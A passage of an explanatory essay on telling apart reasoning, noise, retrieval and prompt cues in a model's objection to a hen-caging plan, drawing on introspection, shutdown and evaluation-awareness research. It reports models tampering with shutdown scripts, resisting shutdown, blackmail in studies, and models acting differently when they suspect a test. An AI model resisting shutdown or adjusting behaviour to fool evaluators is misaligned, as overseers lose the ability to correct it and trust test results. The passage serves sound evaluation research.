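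The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied had the opposite problem. In its replies, it denied any injection, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of one, which faded in the final layers. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how introspection in such models might work, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The new prompt thus made its answers fairly informative. If the producer's model denies that anything disturbed its reasoning, the denial may reflect what its developers trained it to say about itself.

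*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of injection studies and reruns several of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks the case for introspection is generally weakened by other factors that can explain much of what looks like it. Outsiders cannot run these tests on the most promising models, because only the companies that own them can alter their activations. In his view, it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

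### Random draws happen outside the network

In all the injection experiments, the researchers disturbed the activations, but most of the noise behind the 12 objections comes from the random draw. The draw happens after the network has computed its scores, so neither the seed nor the temperature ever enters the network. If runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 2 happen to produce the same text, their activations are also the same, apart from rounding. The activations therefore contain no information about the temperature that is not already in the text, which is enough to explain why the models in the elephant experiment relied on style.

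The only trace a sampling draw leaves is the token it selects. Staff can see that token, such as "hurts", in the text as easily as the model can process it.

The activations may retain how likely each word was before the draw. Through attention, the model could in principle report that "saves" had been far more likely than "hurts". The experiment with "bread" suggests that some Claude models do something similar when they disown a word. But Lindsey chose the words in that experiment at random, and they were badly out of place, whereas "hurts" was one of three natural ways to continue. A typical answer contains hundreds of such draws, mostly between reasonable words, with no anomaly to detect.

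Rounding, by contrast, does alter the activations. Fornasiere and colleagues would like to test whether models can recognise quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in a coarser format and so rounds them more heavily. Even if models can, they might miss the much smaller rounding errors that vary between two ordinary runs.

Staff could still test whether their model can estimate how variable its verdict is. After each of the 100 answers, they would ask the model how often it would reach the same verdict given the same request again. The correct answer is about 12% after an objection and 88% after an approval. They would then show the request and the answer to a different model and ask it to make the same estimate about the first. If the second model's estimates were as good, the first would have shown no privileged access. If the first model's were better, it would have shown some privileged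 access to its own tendencies, though staff can measure those by sending the request 100 times. Even an accurate estimate would not show whether an objection was reasoned.

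## Combining the tests on one disputed answer

Each test excludes different explanations, so the egg producer's staff can learn more from running several tests than from repeating one. They should write down what each explanation predicts before they see any results, because afterwards they could easily fit almost any result to the explanation they favour.

| Explanation | Identical request | Harmless rewording and reordering | Leading words deleted | Hens replaced by machines | Key sentence regenerated | Floor space swapped in the activations |
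|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Verdicts vary | Same objection rate | Same rate | Same rate | Either result | No change |
| Fixed artefact | Same tilt every time | Changes if an edit touches the artefact | No change | No change | Little change | No change |
| Retrieval | Usually stable | Mostly stable | Little change | Falls if the stock complaint no longer fits | May fall | Little change |
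| Prompt cues | Usually stable | Stable while the cue remains | Falls sharply | Depends on the cue | May fall | Little change |
| Independent reasoning | Stable, or split in a close case | Same rate | Mostly unchanged | Objections about suffering disappear | Falls, if the model wrote that step out | Verdict follows the new figure |

Retrieval and independent reasoning would produce similar results until the test that changes the floor space. Even that test is imperfect, because a model that had memorised a minimum floor space for hens might also respond to the new figure.

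### Taking the objection through the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that only require sending requests. Staff already have the noise floor from 100 identical requests, 12 of which drew objections. If only one had, they might have sent another 1,000. If none of those drew a second objection, they could have stopped, because the later tests would have had almost nothing to compare. They could still have judged the one objection on its merits. Twelve objections are enough to continue, but the next comparisons need about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

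Next they fix typos, change the farm's name and swap the order of the options. If the objections disappear whenever "approve" comes first, the cause is the option order, a fixed artefact, and no further tests are needed.

If the rate holds, staff delete the word "responsible" and anything else that invites a welfare concern. If this removes nearly all the objections, they can stop, because the verdict depends on those words. The model may still have done some reasoning to get from "responsible" to hens, as Haiku did in the simulated corn harvest, but its objection was not independent of the prompt. Staff should also try deleting the instructions that favour the plan. If the model then objects in 70 of 100 runs, staff need to explain the original approvals rather than the objections.

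In the fourth step, staff change the facts by replacing the hens with egg-making machines that cannot suffer, while keeping the cages, the dimensions and the savings the same. If the model still objects in about 12 of 100 runs that the occupants would suffer, the inquiry ends there, because the objection doesn't depend on whether anything can suffer. Staff have to read these answers as well as count them, because a model might object that tightly packed machines would overheat, which is a different and sensible objection.

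If the objections about suffering disappear, the model may still be retrieving its answer, because many people have written that machines feel nothing. A harder version of the test describes an invented animal that is calm in tight spaces and panics in open ones. A model repeating complaints about caged animals would object to the smaller cage, while a model working from the description should object to the larger one.

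Resampling comes next because it takes hundreds of runs for each sentence. If objections are just as common when the sentence about suffering is absent, staff can stop treating that sentence as the explanation. They can't yet stop investigating the verdict, because suffering may have influenced it without appearing in the network's written reasoning.

The last step is to swap the floor space figure in the model's activations, which requires access to them. If the verdict changes to match the new figure, staff can stop and conclude that the model worked out a fact about the plan and that its verdict depended on that fact. Reading the figure with a probe would not be enough to show this dependence, even if the probe beat every null model. If the swap doesn't change the verdict, the question stays open, because a second pathway may be producing the same objection.

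### Bayesian updating with invented numbers

Few real results are as clean as these, so staff need a way to combine evidence that only leans one way. Bayes' rule, which explains why Clever Hans's public demonstrations settled nothing, also works with more than two explanations. If $H_i$ is one explanation and $R$ is a result,

$$P(H_i \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(R \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

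In words, multiply each explanation's starting probability by how strongly it predicted the result, then rescale so that the total is 100%.

Consider a variant of the example in which the model objects in nearly every run. Suppose that four explanations start out equally likely, at 25% each. All the numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Probability of a stable objection | Probability of the explanation afterwards |
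|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Retrieval | 0.8 | 40% |
| Prompt cues | 0.5 | 25% |
| Independent reasoning | 0.7 | 35% |

The objection recurs when the request is repeated, which almost rules out noise but does little to distinguish the other three explanations. Sending the request another thousand times would not help, because all three predict that the objection will keep recurring.

The table leaves out fixed artefacts, such as a preference for the first option. An artefact of this kind is stable almost by definition, so we might give it a 0.95 chance of producing a stable objection. If all five explanations start out equally likely, the probabilities become 32% for the artefact, 27% for retrieval, 24% for independent reasoning and 17% for prompt cues, so anyone who treated artefacts as noise would have dismissed the most likely explanation.

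Now suppose that staff have excluded artefacts by shuffling the options, and go back to the four explanations. They delete the leading words and the objection persists. Then they replace the hens with machines and it disappears. Again with invented numbers:

| Explanation | Probability that it survives deletion | Probability that it disappears for machines | Probability of the explanation after both results |
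|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.01 | under 0.01% |
| Retrieval | 0.9 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Prompt cues | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Independent reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

This is progress on prompt cues, but reasoning leads retrieval only because of the 0.4, which is a guess at how often a model that only retrieves would drop the objection when asked about machines. If the true rate is 80%, retrieval and reasoning finish at 50% and 49%. Nobody has measured this rate, and it would be hard to measure without a model known to do nothing but retrieve.

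The equal starting probabilities are also a choice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems pursuing hidden goals, instructs its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when uncertain, which amounts to giving that explanation a high starting probability. The paper acknowledges that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve. This also applies to the hens case, because it is harder to assume that a model cannot work out an objection when similar models have proved open conjectures.

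### A real dispute: models that resist being switched off

In 2025, researchers had to choose between explanations for why some AI models resisted being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown script and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that the three most capable of 13 models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

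Resistance at that rate is not noise. It could come from a drive to survive, but it could also come from unclear instructions, because the models had an unfinished task and nobody had told them clearly whether finishing it or shutting down took priority. Both explanations predict resistance in the original set-up, so more runs of it could not distinguish between them.

Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore changed the instructions. In their version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of runs. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they added that this took priority over everything else and explained which command to run, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also did so when they said that a newer model would replace it and that its machine would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the clarified instructions.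 In another control, the shutdown notice arrived only after the model had finished its task, and the model complied in every run.

The results count heavily against a strong survival drive, which should have caused at least some resistance when the threat was explicit, but they are much less informative about a weak one. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and a model might prefer to keep running but care more about following clear instructions. The DeepMind team accepted that a mild preference was possible and argued only that this experiment was too sensitive to its wording to reveal one.

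Critics replied that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is already doing what worries safety researchers, since staying on helps with almost any task. This is a fair point about risk, but the reanalysis tested a different hypothesis, that models value survival for its own sake. It did not rule out that models conclude through reasoning that they should stay on, and some apparently did in the original set-up.

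Later evidence supports the reanalysis for the models it covered. In a one-week replication published by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with clarified instructions. If the true rate had stayed at 15%, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 runs would have been about one in 11 million.

Thorstad notes, however, that Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 72% of the time after an instruction to allow it, and 67% after a clearer one. Resistance fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team did not test Grok 4, so the team's explanation may not apply to it. Thorstad also cautions that a single study of one task, with most of the persistent resistance in one model, is weak support for broad claims about AI systems that refuse to be switched off.

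Other studies of self-preservation have a similar problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two of them, including the original blackmail study, and concludes that role-play and instruction-following remain possible explanations. The resampling experiments by Macar and colleagues, which the review does not cover, also support this conclusion, because sentences about survival did little to produce the blackmail.

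### Washoe's water bird

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to teach apes language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare that research with studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". She may have invented a compound noun, or she may have signed "water" because there was water and "bird" because there was a bird. She may also have produced so many pairs of signs that a few would look clever by chance.

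Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, eventually recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repeated requests for an orange.

The most eloquent of the 12 objections to the cages could be a case like the producer's water bird. If staff pick it because it reads well, they have selected it for looking like reasoning. They should report how many runs they read, how many contained an objection, and what was in the dull ones.

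Staff also need a baseline for the 12 objections about the hens. Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, because random variation in a model's inputs and outputs makes some departures from it inevitable. Instead of assuming a baseline of zero, staff could ask about a plan that gives nobody a reason to object, such as repainting the barn. If that draws 11 objections in 100 runs, the 12 about the hens are close to what noise alone would produce.

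A good control also keeps the structure of the problem and changes what makes it alarming. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, conflicting instructions may be enough to explain both. Replacing the hens with machines is the same kind of control.

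The comparison with apes has limits, as Summerfield and colleagues admit, because chimpanzees were not getting better at language every few months. The criticism also applies more easily to claims about how often a model does something than to a single good argument. If one objection in 1,000 is that hens at the back of the cage could not reach the water, staff should check the plan even if the objection never recurs.

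### When the model suspects a test

In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's chains of thought also included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This appeared in a third of the runs in which Gemini did not comply at once, and in 89% of the failures that followed an advance instruction to allow shutdown. A model that treats the situation as a puzzle may tamper with a script as a way to solve it.

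Suspicion of this kind is now common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

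A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to detecting when it does act. An investigator with access to the model's internals looks for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed or whether they improved.

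Research is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on their behaviour, but still calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which removing reasoning about the test could make models take more covert actions. Both findings could be right, since a model may change its behaviour only when it can guess what the testers want.

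In the hen example, a model could easily guess that it is being tested on concern for animals, and it might object because objecting looks like the right answer. It would object consistently, even after harmless rewording or without the word "responsible", because the whole request would be the cue. It would drop the objection if the request were about machines, and it might write a good argument each time. Staff could not tell it apart from a model that reasons independently just by sending requests.

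This is why staff can't simply multiply the evidence from several tests. Suppose, once more with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the model recognises all the requests as tests, in which case it gives the approved answer every time. Otherwise, a model that reasons passes each test 90% of the time and a model that retrieves passes 20% of the time. A single pass is then 0.91/0.28 = 3.25 times as likely from the reasoner. Treating five passes as independent gives a ratio of $3.25^5$, or about 363. The correct figure is

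$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^5}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5} \approx 6.3.$$

Even a hundred passes would not raise it, because a perfect record that long would mostly suggest that the model had recognised the tests. The same arithmetic applies to other flaws the tests share, such as a grading program that counts every mention of hens as an objection.

More behavioural testing of the same kind can't reveal why a model responds to signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has only picked up quirks of test prompts from one that changes its behaviour to serve different aims, and notes that the two look the same within the evaluation. The problem already has practical consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned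 being tested so often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of improved training or because they noticed the tests.

Results in which a model mentions a test should still not all be discarded. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

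The egg producer has an advantage over most testers, because a business plan is an ordinary request for a language model. But the altered versions, with egg-making machines in cages or an animal that panics in open spaces, look like part of an experiment. Staff could use a more natural comparison, such as a plan to pack egg-sorting machines into smaller bays, but it would differ from the original in more ways than the capacity to suffer. They could also mix the test requests with real ones and check whether the objection rate depends on how artificial a request looks. With access to the activations, they could suppress the model's representation of being in a test and count the objections again. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that this suppression can make behaviour more like that in ordinary use.
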